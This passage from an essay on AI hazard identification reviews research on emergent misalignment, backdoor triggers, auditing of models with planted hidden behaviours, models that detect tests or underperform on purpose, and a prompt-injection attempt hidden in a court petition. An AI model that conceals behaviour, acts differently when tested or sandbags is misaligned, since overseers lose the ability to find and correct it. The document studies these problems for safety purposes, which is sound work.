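Later experiments differ on how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two. Stopping the training early usually avoided it, with a loss of less than 10 per cent of performance on the task. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work, because the misbehaviour and the coding skill did not develop at clearly separate times in their model. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) shows that the effect depends heavily on minor features of the training data. It also found that most of a misaligned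 model's apparent rapid recovery after a few good examples came from a difference in the length of the answers. The two largest comparisons differ on whether a model's size matters. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports a correlation of 0.67 between size and the severity of misalignment, whereas *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which covers eight models and thirteen training sets, reports no clear relationship.

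So the effect is less general than the first results suggested. But the disagreement still makes completeness harder to claim, because nobody can yet reliably predict from a model and its training data whether the hazard will be present.

Reviewing the data more strictly does not remove the difficulty either. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the insecure code and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence containing a number with sinister associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. That model could still become misaligned. *Position* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning on two harmless sets of preferences, one about aesthetics and one scatological, 5.9 and 4.5 per cent of the coherent answers, respectively, counted as misaligned. These rates are close to some that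 other researchers obtained with deliberately bad data. Either harmless data can cause the problem, or the usual scoring also picks up milder changes in a model's answers. Either way, an analyst learns little about this hazard by checking whether the training data look malicious.

### Testing the finished model

The alternative is to test the trained model and work back from the results to hazards. This takes five steps, and at each step the team has to make a choice that affects what it can find.

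The team begins by choosing domains, which are the broad areas of danger it will test for. McDermid and colleagues compare the lists that two developers were using at about the end of 2024. Google DeepMind had autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. OpenAI had cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Both companies have revised their frameworks since. The developers chose their domains by judging which capabilities could lead to catastrophe, and their judgements differed, since only OpenAI listed persuasion and only Google DeepMind listed machine-learning research. Neither list of severe risks has an obvious place for the answers that Betley and colleagues got, although developers also run broader tests for harmful output. McDermid and colleagues point out that the domains are not hazards in the usual engineering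 sense, and compare them to what aerospace engineers call particular risks, such as an engine that bursts and cuts fuel, power and hydraulic lines at once.

Within each domain, the team then elicits capabilities, which means trying to get the model to perform as well as it can. The team may give the model standard questions or practical tasks, reword the prompts, supply tools, allow many attempts, or measure how much better people do a task with the model's help. If the model completes three of ten computer intrusions, the team has learned that it can complete at least three, but somebody with better tools might get it to complete six.

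Next the team explores without a fixed target, in case something dangerous lies outside the planned tests. In red teaming, people attack the model or try to provoke bad behaviour in any way they can think of. In automated auditing, another AI model does the probing. One such tool, Petri, expands short written instructions, called seeds, into long conversations with the model under test. The choice of seeds can narrow this exploration. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used Petri with 106 seeds, mostly its default ones, and found that they concentrated on a fairly narrow set of scenarios, largely opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. An auditor who starts from these seeds is less likely to notice that a model flatters people.

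Then the team has to turn findings into hazards. Suppose an audit shows that the model tends to agree with users who are wrong. In an app for writing birthday poems, this hardly matters. In the medicine assistant, a parent might ask, "She weighs 22, so 330 milligrams, right?" The hazard is that the assistant confirms an unsafe dose, and to identify it, somebody has to know that parents use the assistant and may give weights in pounds. McDermid and colleagues note that a capability for autonomous action could be used to produce pictures of cats or to help find early signs of cancer. They also note that attacks on a model's safeguards may succeed tens of per cent of the time, while a traditional safety target might be one dangerous failure in a million operations, but whether the first figure is unacceptable depends on what the model is for.

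Finally, the team has to decide when to stop. A HAZOP ends when its table is complete, but testing a model through conversation has no set end point. Most teams stop when the time or money runs out, which has no connection with how much remains to be found. A better rule uses the findings. Suppose a red team has recorded 200 failures and sorted them into kinds, and 12 of these kinds have turned up only once. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, published a formula that estimates the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. It divides the number of kinds seen once by the number of failures, which here gives 12/200, or 6 per cent. The team could agree in advance to continue until this falls below 1 per cent. The estimate assumes that the team goes on searching in the same way, so it does not cover failures that this way of searching can't reach.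 It also takes no account of severity, although a rare failure may be the worst one.

For a test programme, "systematic" can mean that the team wrote down its domains and the reason for each, recorded its prompts, tools and number of attempts, and fixed a stopping rule before it began. Another team could then repeat the work and criticise it. But the team systematically covers only its own list of domains and prompts, because nobody has a list of the model's behaviours to work through.

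### Audits of models with planted flaws

Researchers can measure how much a search finds if they plant the flaws themselves. Sheshadri and colleagues, who also used Petri's seeds, did this on a larger scale than earlier studies. They trained versions of Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version defers to users even when they are wrong, one favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and one gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They planted each behaviour using either sample conversations that showed it or documents that described it. They also used two methods of training the models not to admit to the behaviour, which made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

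The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each model until it had written 25,000 tokens (word-pieces) and then made ten guesses. Another model judged whether any guess was right. The agent made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs with a correct guess |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
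| Summaries of conversations from Petri | 30.9% |
| A tool that changes the model's internal activity to favour honesty | 22.3% |
| Batches of prompts that supply the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Batches of prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Batches of prompts that make the model continue a plain text | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, a helper model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results at once. When the agent had to write such prompts itself, it did no better than with chat alone, partly because it often didn't use the tool.

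Even the best figure means that the behaviour went unidentified in more than four runs out of ten, and results varied widely with how the models were trained. The best tools helped mainly with models that had learned from documents. For models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training not to admit the behaviour, the average across tools was 22.2 per cent, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which of their models best resembles a future model with a flaw that nobody planted. They suspect that planted flaws may be easier to find, because the narrow training used to plant them leaves clear traces inside a model.

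Repeating an audit helps less when a behaviour is hard to find. If each run had an independent 35.5 per cent chance of success, five runs would find the behaviour about 89 per cent of the time. In practice, the chance varies widely between behaviours. With chat alone, the agent identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. In one group of models, it identified a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. At that rate, five runs would find the bias about 28 per cent of the time.

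Sometimes the agent had the evidence but misread it. One model becomes much more cheerful as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this explicitly, but agents mistook it for flattery.

The test was easier than a real audit because the agent knew there was something to find and was not penalised for wrong guesses. A developer auditing a new model cannot check its guesses against a known answer and must investigate every suspicion. On the other hand, a stronger auditor would probably do better than this one. People have sometimes done better too. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective. In another exercise, teams that could only converse with the models could not identify those trained to underperform on tests.

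### When a test finds nothing

Developers often want to argue that a model is safe because it cannot do something dangerous. Feakins and colleagues mention that researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have built several argument templates, including one for a "cyber inability argument". The evidence for such an argument consists largely of failed attempts to elicit the capability.

A failed attempt to find a capability is stronger evidence of its absence the more likely the attempt was to succeed if the capability was there. If a model has some flaw with probability *p* before testing, and a test finds the flaw with probability *d* if it exists and never raises false alarms, the probability of a flaw after a clean result is *p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*). With *p* at 50 per cent, a test that finds 95 per cent of flaws lowers the probability to about 5 per cent. With *d* at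 58 per cent, the best figure in the table, it falls to about 30 per cent, and with *d* at 22 per cent only to about 44. The audits measured hidden behaviours, not capabilities, so these numbers are only illustrations, but they show why a clean result from a weak test is only weak evidence that a flaw is absent.

One reason for a low *d* is that testers put limited effort or imagination into elicitation. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, argue that testers often can't tell whether they have drawn out everything a system can do, and that most testing is likely to fall short. They give no measurements, but Betley and colleagues' experiments contain an example. When the researchers put their questions in the form of a Python template, the rate of misaligned answers rose in all the models they had trained on insecure code. Some of those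 models had seemed free of the problem when asked the same questions in ordinary English, so a tester who used only ordinary English would have missed it.

A model's behaviour can also depend on a cue that the tester never supplies. Betley and colleagues produced models that misbehaved only when a trigger, such as a particular word, appeared in the user's message. Attempts to remove a flaw can have a similar effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work by Dubiński and colleagues on three mitigations used in production. The mitigations reduced misbehaviour, but particular prompts, including harmless ones, still elicited it.

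The cue could also be the test itself. Test prompts often look like test prompts, with an invented company, a tidy dilemma and unusually high stakes. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that red teams have increasing trouble with models that can detect and adapt to testing. If a model behaves differently when its input looks like a test, more tests in the same style will all give the same reassuring result, and the team may wrongly treat the number of tests as strong evidence. The model that praised only Anthropic's researchers is a simple version of this problem. It behaved normally towards everybody else, and the agent with chat alone rarely caught it. The agent did much better when it could make the model write the user's side of the conversation, because the model then invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the cue. For models that had learned by either route, with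 the weaker training against admission, this worked in 15 and 14 of 16 runs.

A positive finding doesn't have this weakness. If a red team gets a model to give instructions for making a poison, the model can produce them, even if many others tried and failed. Testing is therefore useful for adding hazards to a list, but it is a poor way to show that the list is complete.

### Joining the two directions

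Analysts who start from a stated use know what would count as harm, but can't foresee what the model has learned in training. Testers who start from the trained model can discover odd behaviour, but need a stated use to explain why it matters. Several researchers have proposed ways to combine the two approaches.

McDermid and colleagues suggest that test results could supply prompts for conventional hazard analysis, which they call deviation classes by analogy with HAZOP. Testers might report that a model agrees with users' mistakes, invents sources, or copes badly when conditions differ from those in its training data. An analyst would then apply each class to a particular use. McDermid and colleagues' example is a car that has learned to drive in France and now has to drive in Germany. The analyst would ask whether there are different road signs, whether the same signs mean the same thing,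 and whether they are the same size, so that the car can recognise them from as far away.

This would help with HAZOP's crowded OTHER THAN cell, since each class describes one way an answer can be wrong. Developers could also do the testing once and pass the classes to everyone who builds on the model. But the classes contain only what the testers noticed, so any hazard they missed will also be missing from every application's analysis. McDermid and colleagues call the idea speculative. They say that "deviation" works for conventional systems because those systems have a tight enough scope to say what they are deviating from.

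*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, by Habli, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York (2025), proposes a single safety case with a place for both kinds of work. BIG stands for Balanced, Integrated and Grounded, and the paper describes the argument as a whole-system approach. McDermid, Jia and Habli, who all worked on the paper, also sketch a modular case of this sort in their comparison of upstream and downstream safety. One module of the BIG argument argues that the use of the AI is ethically acceptable, weighing safety alongside fairness, privacy and other principles. Another covers the whole system in its setting, including its hazards and human oversight. A third covers any model trained for one purpose, such as recognising pedestrians. The last covers a general-purpose model, with evidence mainly from capability tests and red teaming.

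This structure is attractive because a developer can't argue only about the model. Good test results fill one module, and a reviewer can see whether anybody has written the module about the hospital or the road. It also gives the people who test the model and the people who deploy it a common document. However, the structure helps to present hazards, not to find them. In the sketch, the argument for a purpose-specific model assumes that the system safety process has already identified what the model must do to be safe, and this assumption again sits in a side oval. The general-purpose module is also the least developed, since McDermid and colleagues can point to published guidance for the system and for purpose-specific models, but only to initial work for general-purpose ones. Somebody also has to connect the findings in one module to the hazards in another. If testers report that the model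 agrees with mistaken users, the case improves only when the people writing the system module connect this with the parent and the 330 milligrams.

Wisakanto and colleagues organise the search differently. They adapt probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear and aerospace engineers use to estimate how likely a chain of events is and how much damage it would do. They start from what they call aspects of an AI system, which are its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, and its affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do, such as send messages or run programs). The assessor asks what hazards each aspect could create and traces paths from the aspect to harm in society. She also works backwards from possible harms to the aspects that could contribute. She then assigns each path to broad bands of likelihood and severity, often a factor of ten wide, and records her reasons.

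For the medicine assistant, she might combine knowledge of drugs, skill at persuasion and the ability to send messages. Together these could lead a parent to put off calling a doctor because a daily message says the fever is normal. A company that listed only the intended uses might miss this, and so might a tester who examined each ability separately. The method also gives an assessor something to work through when there are no past accidents to consult. Wisakanto and colleagues criticise safety cases for letting developers choose a conveniently narrow setting, and a search that begins with the system's abilities is harder to narrow in that way.

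Like HAZOP's parameters, the taxonomy of aspects limits the search to what it contains, even though Wisakanto and colleagues say that they derive it from first principles. The number of combinations also grows quickly. With 20 capabilities, 15 fields of knowledge and 10 affordances, there are 3,000 ways to take one of each, and 28,500 ways to take two capabilities with one field and one affordance. Wisakanto and colleagues describe their procedure as sampling, so an assessor must choose which combinations to consider. She also needs to know which capabilities the model has, and she can find out only by testing, which shows the minimum the model can do. Wisakanto and colleagues include learned behaviour and deception among internal hazards, which would give her a reason to consider tendencies like those that appeared after training on insecure code, but she could not work out from the aspects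 that a particular model trained on that code praises Nazis.

Nobody has yet shown how many hazards an assessor finds with this method that she would otherwise have missed. Researchers could partly test this by planting flaws in a model and giving it to two groups for the same number of hours. One group would work through the aspects while the other explored freely, and the researchers would count how many of the planted flaws each group recorded.

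## Checklists built from past incidents

Wisakanto and colleagues' method suits systems that have had no accidents to learn from. Where there have been accidents, engineers usually turn them into a checklist, so that a team analysing a new system can check for the kinds of problems earlier systems had. A checklist takes little effort to use, and it can alert a team to hazards its members would not have thought of.

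### From an accident to a prompt

Somebody first has to report an incident, and an investigator has to work out its cause. An analyst then groups it with other incidents that had the same cause and writes a question or short phrase to remind future teams of the whole group.

In October 1960 a Lockheed Electra taking off from Boston flew into a flock of starlings. Several of its four engines lost power, and 62 people died in the crash. A single flock can make several engines fail together, which an analyst who considers one engine at a time would treat as a very unlikely coincidence. After the crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed standards for how well turbine engines must cope with birds. A checklist that draws on this crash should prompt analysts to consider what a flock could do to all the engines at once.

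The checklist item on bird strikes later needed correcting. In January 2009 an Airbus leaving New York hit Canada geese, lost thrust in both engines and ditched in the Hudson River. Everyone survived. Engineers had considered birds for decades, but the largest bird in that engine's certification tests had weighed four pounds, and the geese weighed about eight pounds each.

Corrections like this depend on steady reporting. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the FAA. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others also collect them. Air traffic staff supply 7 per cent of the reports and add detail to another 7 per cent that others also submitted.

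In US aviation, pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can also report errors and near misses of all kinds to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs it because people would find it harder to trust the FAA, which can punish them, with reports of their own mistakes. NASA removes the names, and with some exceptions the FAA can't use a report against the person who sent it. The National Transportation Safety Board, which also has no regulatory powers, investigates accidents. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as events that do harm, so a good reporting system can often reveal a hazard to add to a checklist before anyone is hurt.

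Other industries have found this hard to copy. US railways have a similar scheme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies took part.

### What a completed checklist shows

A completed checklist shows that the team considered every kind of hazard on the list. The claim that hazard identification is complete also requires every significant hazard of the new system to belong to one of those kinds, and completing the checklist gives no information about whether they all do.

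Showing that a team considered the known kinds of hazard is still useful, because teams forget them. The two English hospital teams that left omitted doses out of their FMEAs would have found them on a checklist made from their own trust's incident reports. All eight HAZOP teams in Mukharror and colleagues' study missed the corrosion, erosion and temperature scenarios that are in the published offshore standard for pressure vessels. Every team recorded overpressure, the most frequent cause in accident records, which accounted for 45.2 per cent of pressure vessel failures in a study that Mukharror and colleagues cite. If teams tend to remember the common causes unaided, a checklist helps most with the less common ones.

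The UK Ministry of Defence's *Hazard Identification and Analysis* (2007), since replaced, recommended a checklist for most analyses but said it should not be the only method unless the system was a standard installation whose hazards had already been studied in more detail. Teams buying existing equipment with a known history still had to look for hazards from new connections, surroundings or uses. A checklist can therefore be enough for a system that closely copies earlier ones and operates in the same setting.

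A team that relies on a checklist built from past incidents will miss new kinds of hazard, however carefully it works. In May 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a petition to a Brazilian labour court reportedly contained hidden text meant to manipulate Galileu, an AI tool. Before courts used language models, the text of a petition could mislead a judge but could not instruct the court's software, so people compiling a checklist from earlier software faults would have had no reason to include this hazard.

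### Estimating how much is still missing

I. J. Good's formula, the Good–Turing estimate, can help a red team decide when to stop, and it also measures how mature a record of incidents is. If an industry has recorded 200 incidents and 30 kinds have occurred only once, the chance that the next incident will be of an unseen kind is about 30/200, or 15 per cent. About three of the next 20 incidents would be of kinds the checklist has no prompt for.

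We can see why this works by removing each of the 200 incidents in turn and checking whether its kind appears among the other 199. It doesn't if that kind has occurred only once, which is true of 30 incidents. Those 30 would have surprised someone who knew only the other incidents. The next incident should therefore have about a 15% chance of being a surprise, provided that it comes from the same source.

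The estimate is rough when the record is small. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its worst-case average squared error is between 0.608/*n* and 0.618/*n*. For 200 incidents, the square root of that error is about 5.5 percentage points, so the true chance could easily be 10 or 20 per cent.

The estimate also assumes that incidents are independent draws from one unchanging source. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026), which applies the estimate to machine learning, states this assumption. It is reasonable for an industry whose equipment changes slowly, but AI developers regularly give their models new abilities. Suppose all 200 incidents involved an assistant that could only answer questions, and its developer then lets it make payments. If a tenth of next year's incidents come from payments and all of these are of new kinds, the chance that an incident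 is of a new kind rises from 15 per cent to 0.9 × 15 + 10 = 23.5 per cent, an increase that no one could have predicted from the old record.

The kinds of AI incidents being reported have already changed. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* shows that reports about systems that generate images, voices or video have risen sharply since 2022, to around half the total. The share of incidents that analysts attribute to a lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021.

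The answer also depends on what counts as a kind. Between May and July 2026, the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents, which Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted into ten themes. No theme has only one incident (the smallest, economic and employment harms, has five), so the estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is 0/148, or zero. If every incident counts as its own kind, the estimate is 148/148, or 100 per cent. Atherton offers the themes only as a way of organising the incidents, and the zero is no reason to think that no new kinds of AI incident remain.

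Pal and colleagues found the same effect in data from wearable movement sensors. They first sorted 1,533 recordings into 14 kinds of activity. When they also distinguished the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of the movement, the same recordings fell into 78 kinds, and a larger share of the data belonged to kinds with few examples. A sensible rule for a checklist is to count two incidents as the same kind if one prompt would have led a team to both. "Fraud" is too broad, because a team could tick it after considering only stolen passwords. People will still disagree about what counts as one kind, so anyone who quotes a figure such as 15 per cent should publish the list of kinds with it.

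### The record for AI

The AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, are two of the main public collections of AI incidents. Researchers at MIT label the database's incidents in a tracker and maintain a separate repository of risks described in published documents.

| Collection | What an entry is | Size | How entries get in |
|---|---|---|---|
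| AI Incident Database | An event in which an AI system reportedly did harm or nearly did | Incident numbers up to at least 1783 in 2026 | People submit reports, mostly from the press, and editors select and group them |
| OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* | A news event in which AI did harm or plausibly could | About 19,565 in early December 2026 | Language models sort news articles |
| MIT AI Risk Repository's incident tracker | An incident from the AI Incident Database, with labels for cause, domain and severity | Depends on the database | A language model adds the labels |
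| MIT's risk repository | A risk that a published document describes | 777 at its launch in 2024 | Researchers extract them from existing lists |

The AI Incident Database is growing faster. It added 101 incident numbers from August to October 2025, then 108, 109 and 148 in the three-month periods that followed. But Atherton, its lead editor, warns against reading these counts as a measure of how often AI does harm. Some incidents are added years after they happen, such as a wrongful arrest from 2021 that was added in mid-2026. At least 15 of the 148 come from Kosovo, because Atherton noticed manipulated videos around an election there and searched back through the local press. Several incidents with AI agents from the end of July came in after his cut-off.

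The OECD's total is more than ten times as large, partly because it includes what the OECD calls hazards. In safety engineering a hazard is a state of a system, but the OECD uses the word for an event that could plausibly lead to harm. One entry from December 2026 records Elon Musk's warning in interviews that AI could cause human extinction. An engineer can't learn from this entry how any particular system might fail.

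According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, software collects about 1,000 news events a day that mention AI, and language models from OpenAI then classify which are incidents or hazards. The page gives the resulting number as around 10 a day in one place and 30 in another. The monitor's total was about 14,652 in an OECD count from early May 2026, so it has grown by about 23 a day since then. The OECD does not independently verify the articles. It adds articles to an event for only four days, and says that later ones are likely to appear as a separate event. Such duplicates distort the Good–Turing estimate, because a kind of incident that has happened once can look as if it has happened twice.

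Both collections rely heavily on journalists, who choose stories that are interesting. If an assistant gives a parent the wrong dose and the child is sick for a day, the parent may never connect the two, and newspapers probably won't hear of it. A Good–Turing estimate from press reports therefore gives the chance that the next *reported* incident will be of a new kind. Fashions in reporting also affect the estimate. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, and finds that some take up a growing share of the coverage while others come and go or decline.

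Press reports also rarely include the kind of investigation that made the bird-strike item useful. On 22 March 2026 a Serve Robotics delivery robot reportedly hit a bus shelter in Chicago after failing to detect the glass. Two days later a robot from another company, Coco, hit a Chicago bus shelter, and the title of that entry gives no cause. If the second robot also missed the glass, "transparent obstacles" is a good prompt for anyone designing a delivery robot, but if its steering failed, the two crashes belong under different prompts. Somebody would need to examine the robot or its logs to find out.

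Even the developer of a language model may be unable to say why it gave a harmful answer. An analyst can still write a checklist question from the outcome, such as "Could the assistant encourage a user's delusion?" That question covers the harm it names, but a question based on a cause can also lead a team to harms that have not happened yet. Wei and Heim describe incident investigation and analysis in AI as immature, and say that the independent databases often lack the information needed to learn from an event.

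Analysts also disagree about how to classify the same report. For the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two people with backgrounds in AI research independently labelled reports of ten incidents. Their agreement was 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the risk level under the EU's AI Act, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The researchers then compared eight language models with the labels the two people had agreed on after discussion. On the EU risk level, four models did worse than chance. Clearer instructions brought the best model up to the human level, but the researchers wrote those instructions using the same ten incidents. They acknowledge that the sample is small and plan a larger test. Until then, a trend in the tracker's labels could partly reflect how the model applies the categories.

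### Duties to report

Companies know about incidents that never reach the press, and the law is beginning to require them to report some. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, usually within 15 days, and lets them send an incomplete report first. But *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) explains that a new law has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, so Article 73 is unlikely to produce many reports before then. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

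When Wei and Heim surveyed the law in July 2025, the United States had no such requirement for general-purpose AI. California passed one, SB 53, that September. Since January 2026, it has required developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which also requires incident reports, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, April 2026).

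These reports could be more informative than newspaper articles, because the developer has the logs. But the California law is aimed at disasters, such as deaths after somebody steals a model or its developer loses control of it. A wrong dose given to one child would not qualify. The state will publish anonymous summaries instead of the reports, and a summary may not contain enough about causes for anyone to write a checklist prompt.

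The legal definition of an incident also affects what companies report. Wei and Heim describe a study of US states whose data-breach laws exempted encrypted data. Companies in those states did not report breaches in which the thieves also took the encryption key. When states closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent. An AI checklist based on mandatory reports would have similar gaps wherever the definition lets a company stay silent. Wei and Heim therefore recommend considering voluntary reporting as well, especially for near misses, though they doubt that competing AI companies would cooperate as airlines have.

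### Incidents and imagined risks

MIT's risk repository differs from a checklist of past incidents because it lists risks that people thought worth recording, whether or not they had happened. It sorts them into seven domains and 24 subdomains. A team using such a list can consider, for example, whether its model could help somebody make a new pathogen, even if no such incident has occurred.

That is an important advantage for rare and severe harms, but it is hard to judge how complete the list is. The Good–Turing estimate is little help because it needs independent observations, and people who write lists of AI risks read one another's lists. Twenty documents may mention the same risk because it is obvious, or because nineteen of them copied it. A short section of a list isn't reassuring either. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*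 that the areas where their survey found few unsolved problems may simply be the least explored.

Incidents supply details that people are unlikely to imagine. The AI Incident Database has two cases from Florida in which scammers reportedly sent the owners of a missing dog an AI-generated picture of it and asked for money to pay the vet. A list of hypothesised risks would probably cover this under "fraud", but few analysts would think of this particular scam. People who run a lost-pet website and know of the two incidents could warn owners not to pay for treatment until they have spoken to the vet themselves.

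## The analysts: competence, team composition and independence

Every method described so far depends on the people who use it. A checklist prompt about corrosion, for example, helps only someone who knows which metals corrode in which fluids. Safety cases therefore commonly describe the team as well as the method. They list names, job titles, qualifications and years of experience, and sometimes add that an outsider reviewed the work.

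### What each person contributes

In the HAZOP of the cooling-water line, the leader's job is to know the method, keep the team to it, and ask again when somebody says too quickly that something can't happen. The designers know why the pipe should carry 20 cubic metres an hour and how the condenser behaves with less. The operators know how people really run the still, for example that the night shift opens a bypass when the strainer clogs. A maintenance fitter may know that the hot-water connection has the same thread as the cold one. A reviewer who did not attend the meetings then reads the worksheet and asks why the team rejected some causes as not credible.

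Under US rules for plants with highly hazardous chemicals, the hazard analysis team must have expertise in engineering and in operating the process. It must also include an employee with experience of that particular process and someone who knows the analysis method.

To support the completeness claim, a team needs knowledge, varied viewpoints and the freedom to raise unwelcome hazards, and it can have one without the others. Five chemical engineers who trained together may know a great deal and still all overlook the same hazard. An operator may know that the night shift has disabled the low-flow trip but keep quiet because the manager who approved it is in the room. Clients can also limit a team's freedom. Some clients of the Process Improvement Institute, for example, did not want startup and shutdown analysed.

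Independent reviewers have more freedom but usually less knowledge of the system, because they have spent less time with it. The UK Ministry of Defence uses independent safety auditors to get some of each. *Measuring Hazard Identification*, by Caseley, Guerra and Froome, describes these auditors as qualified professionals with significant experience, generally regarded as trusted third parties. As the customer, the ministry normally negotiates their access to all the contractor's design documentation, so they depend less on the contractor's goodwill.

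### How much analysts find

Caseley and colleagues also summarise experiments by the Finnish researcher Jouko Suokas, who tried to measure how well hazard analysis works. For the most part he relied on several teams using different techniques, and on accident and incident reports. He proposed three measures, which gave these results for HAZOP:

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Hazards that one person or team found, divided by all the hazards that anyone found in the experiment | 100 per cent in only one of three studies; as low as 50 per cent on a broader count |
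| Coverage | Hazards that the method found, divided by all those in the experiment that the method is meant to look for | 89 per cent |
| Validity | Hazards that the method found and that appear in accident reports, divided by all the hazards in those reports | 71 per cent |

The 89 per cent is high partly because it leaves out hazards that nobody found and hazards of a kind that HAZOP does not look for. Suppose the participants in an experiment find 150 hazards between them, 100 of which are of a kind that HAZOP looks for. A HAZOP that finds 89 of those 100 has a coverage of 89 per cent, although it has found only 59 per cent of the combined list. Taylor and colleagues' figure for HAZOP was much lower, at 35 per cent, partly because they also counted hazards from operator actions.

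Validity is a harder test because the accident reports come from outside the experiment. HAZOP's validity was 71 per cent, so it missed more than a quarter of the hazards in those reports. This figure may be too high, since Caseley and colleagues point out that accidents may not have revealed all of a system's hazards by the time its owner takes it out of service.

The reliability results show how much hazard identification depends on the analysts. The broader count included deviations (events that can lead to an accident) and determining factors (lasting weaknesses in the system). Two analysts may agree that methanol can escape from the condenser, while only one lists a corroded tube as a cause. Missing that cause matters because a safeguard against a stopped pump does not address corrosion.

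In one case, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards. Caseley and colleagues don't explain why. An experienced analyst may dismiss events she has never seen, or go straight to familiar problems without following the method, but a single case could also be due to chance. In another case, the analysts missed over 40 per cent of one subsystem's hazards. Caseley and colleagues know of no published use of Suokas's measures in industry, so these figures come from a few experiments.

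*Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards and operability (HAZOP) studies* (2025) compared the safeguards recorded in 16 HAZOPs of similar Indonesian oil and gas facilities with those on each plant's piping and instrumentation diagram. The comparison covered control systems, alarms that require someone to respond, automatic safety functions, and mechanical devices such as pressure safety valves. Completeness varied significantly with the experience of the facilitator, who leads the HAZOP, and with how consistently people applied the method. Safeguard identification tended to improve when companies repeated a HAZOP in later years.

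Safeguards are easier to check than hazards because the diagram shows them. A team could list every valve on the drawing and still miss a reaction that none of the valves would stop, so the result isn't a detection rate for hazards. The comparison also relies on the accuracy of the process information, because even an experienced leader will analyse the wrong design if the drawing is outdated. The researchers examined this accuracy as a second influence, and Suokas had noticed it too.

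Experience made less difference among the eight HAZOP teams that Mukharror and colleagues studied, since even the best team recorded only about a third of the reference scenarios.

### What a list of CVs supports

A reviewer can use CVs to rule out some causes of a poor hazard list. If a team includes a chemist, someone on it probably knows when urethane freezes. But the team at the Danish distillation unit did know this and still underrated the danger.

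CVs are much weaker evidence of how many hazards a team found. In a military procurement that Caseley and colleagues studied, a ministry assessor judged from CVs and work histories that both rival contractors' principal safety engineers were competent. Yet each contractor's hazard log lacked hazards that the other's contained. If capable analysts differ as much as Suokas's did, a fully qualified team can still miss a large share of the hazards that another qualified team would have found.

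A company could get stronger evidence by testing its analysts. It could give them the drawings of an older plant that has run for decades, withhold the accident and maintenance records, and count how many of the recorded hazards they find. This would apply Suokas's validity measure to a team instead of a method, though the result would only carry over to a new plant that resembled the old one. Attendance records would also help, because they can show whether the team's chemist was in the room when it discussed the reactor, which a CV can't.

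### Who can foresee the hazards of a general-purpose model

A chemical company can hire people who have run cooling systems for thirty years. Nobody has comparable experience with a current general-purpose model, and its developer may replace it within a year. The possible hazards also span too many subjects for one expert to assess. A biologist can judge whether an answer would help someone grow a pathogen, but she has no special insight into whether the model's replies could discourage a lonely user from seeing a doctor.

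Model developers and hazard analysts also have different backgrounds. Developers know how training can go wrong, but few have led a HAZOP or drawn a control structure. Safety engineers can do both, but may not know that fine-tuning a model on insecure code can change its answers about unrelated subjects. Ziosi and colleagues report only limited use of system safety engineering and hazard analysis on the most advanced AI. They also find that most AI risk standards date from before general-purpose models and that there is little stable scientific consensus. An assessor reading an AI hazard team's CVs therefore has no settled standard of competence to compare them with.

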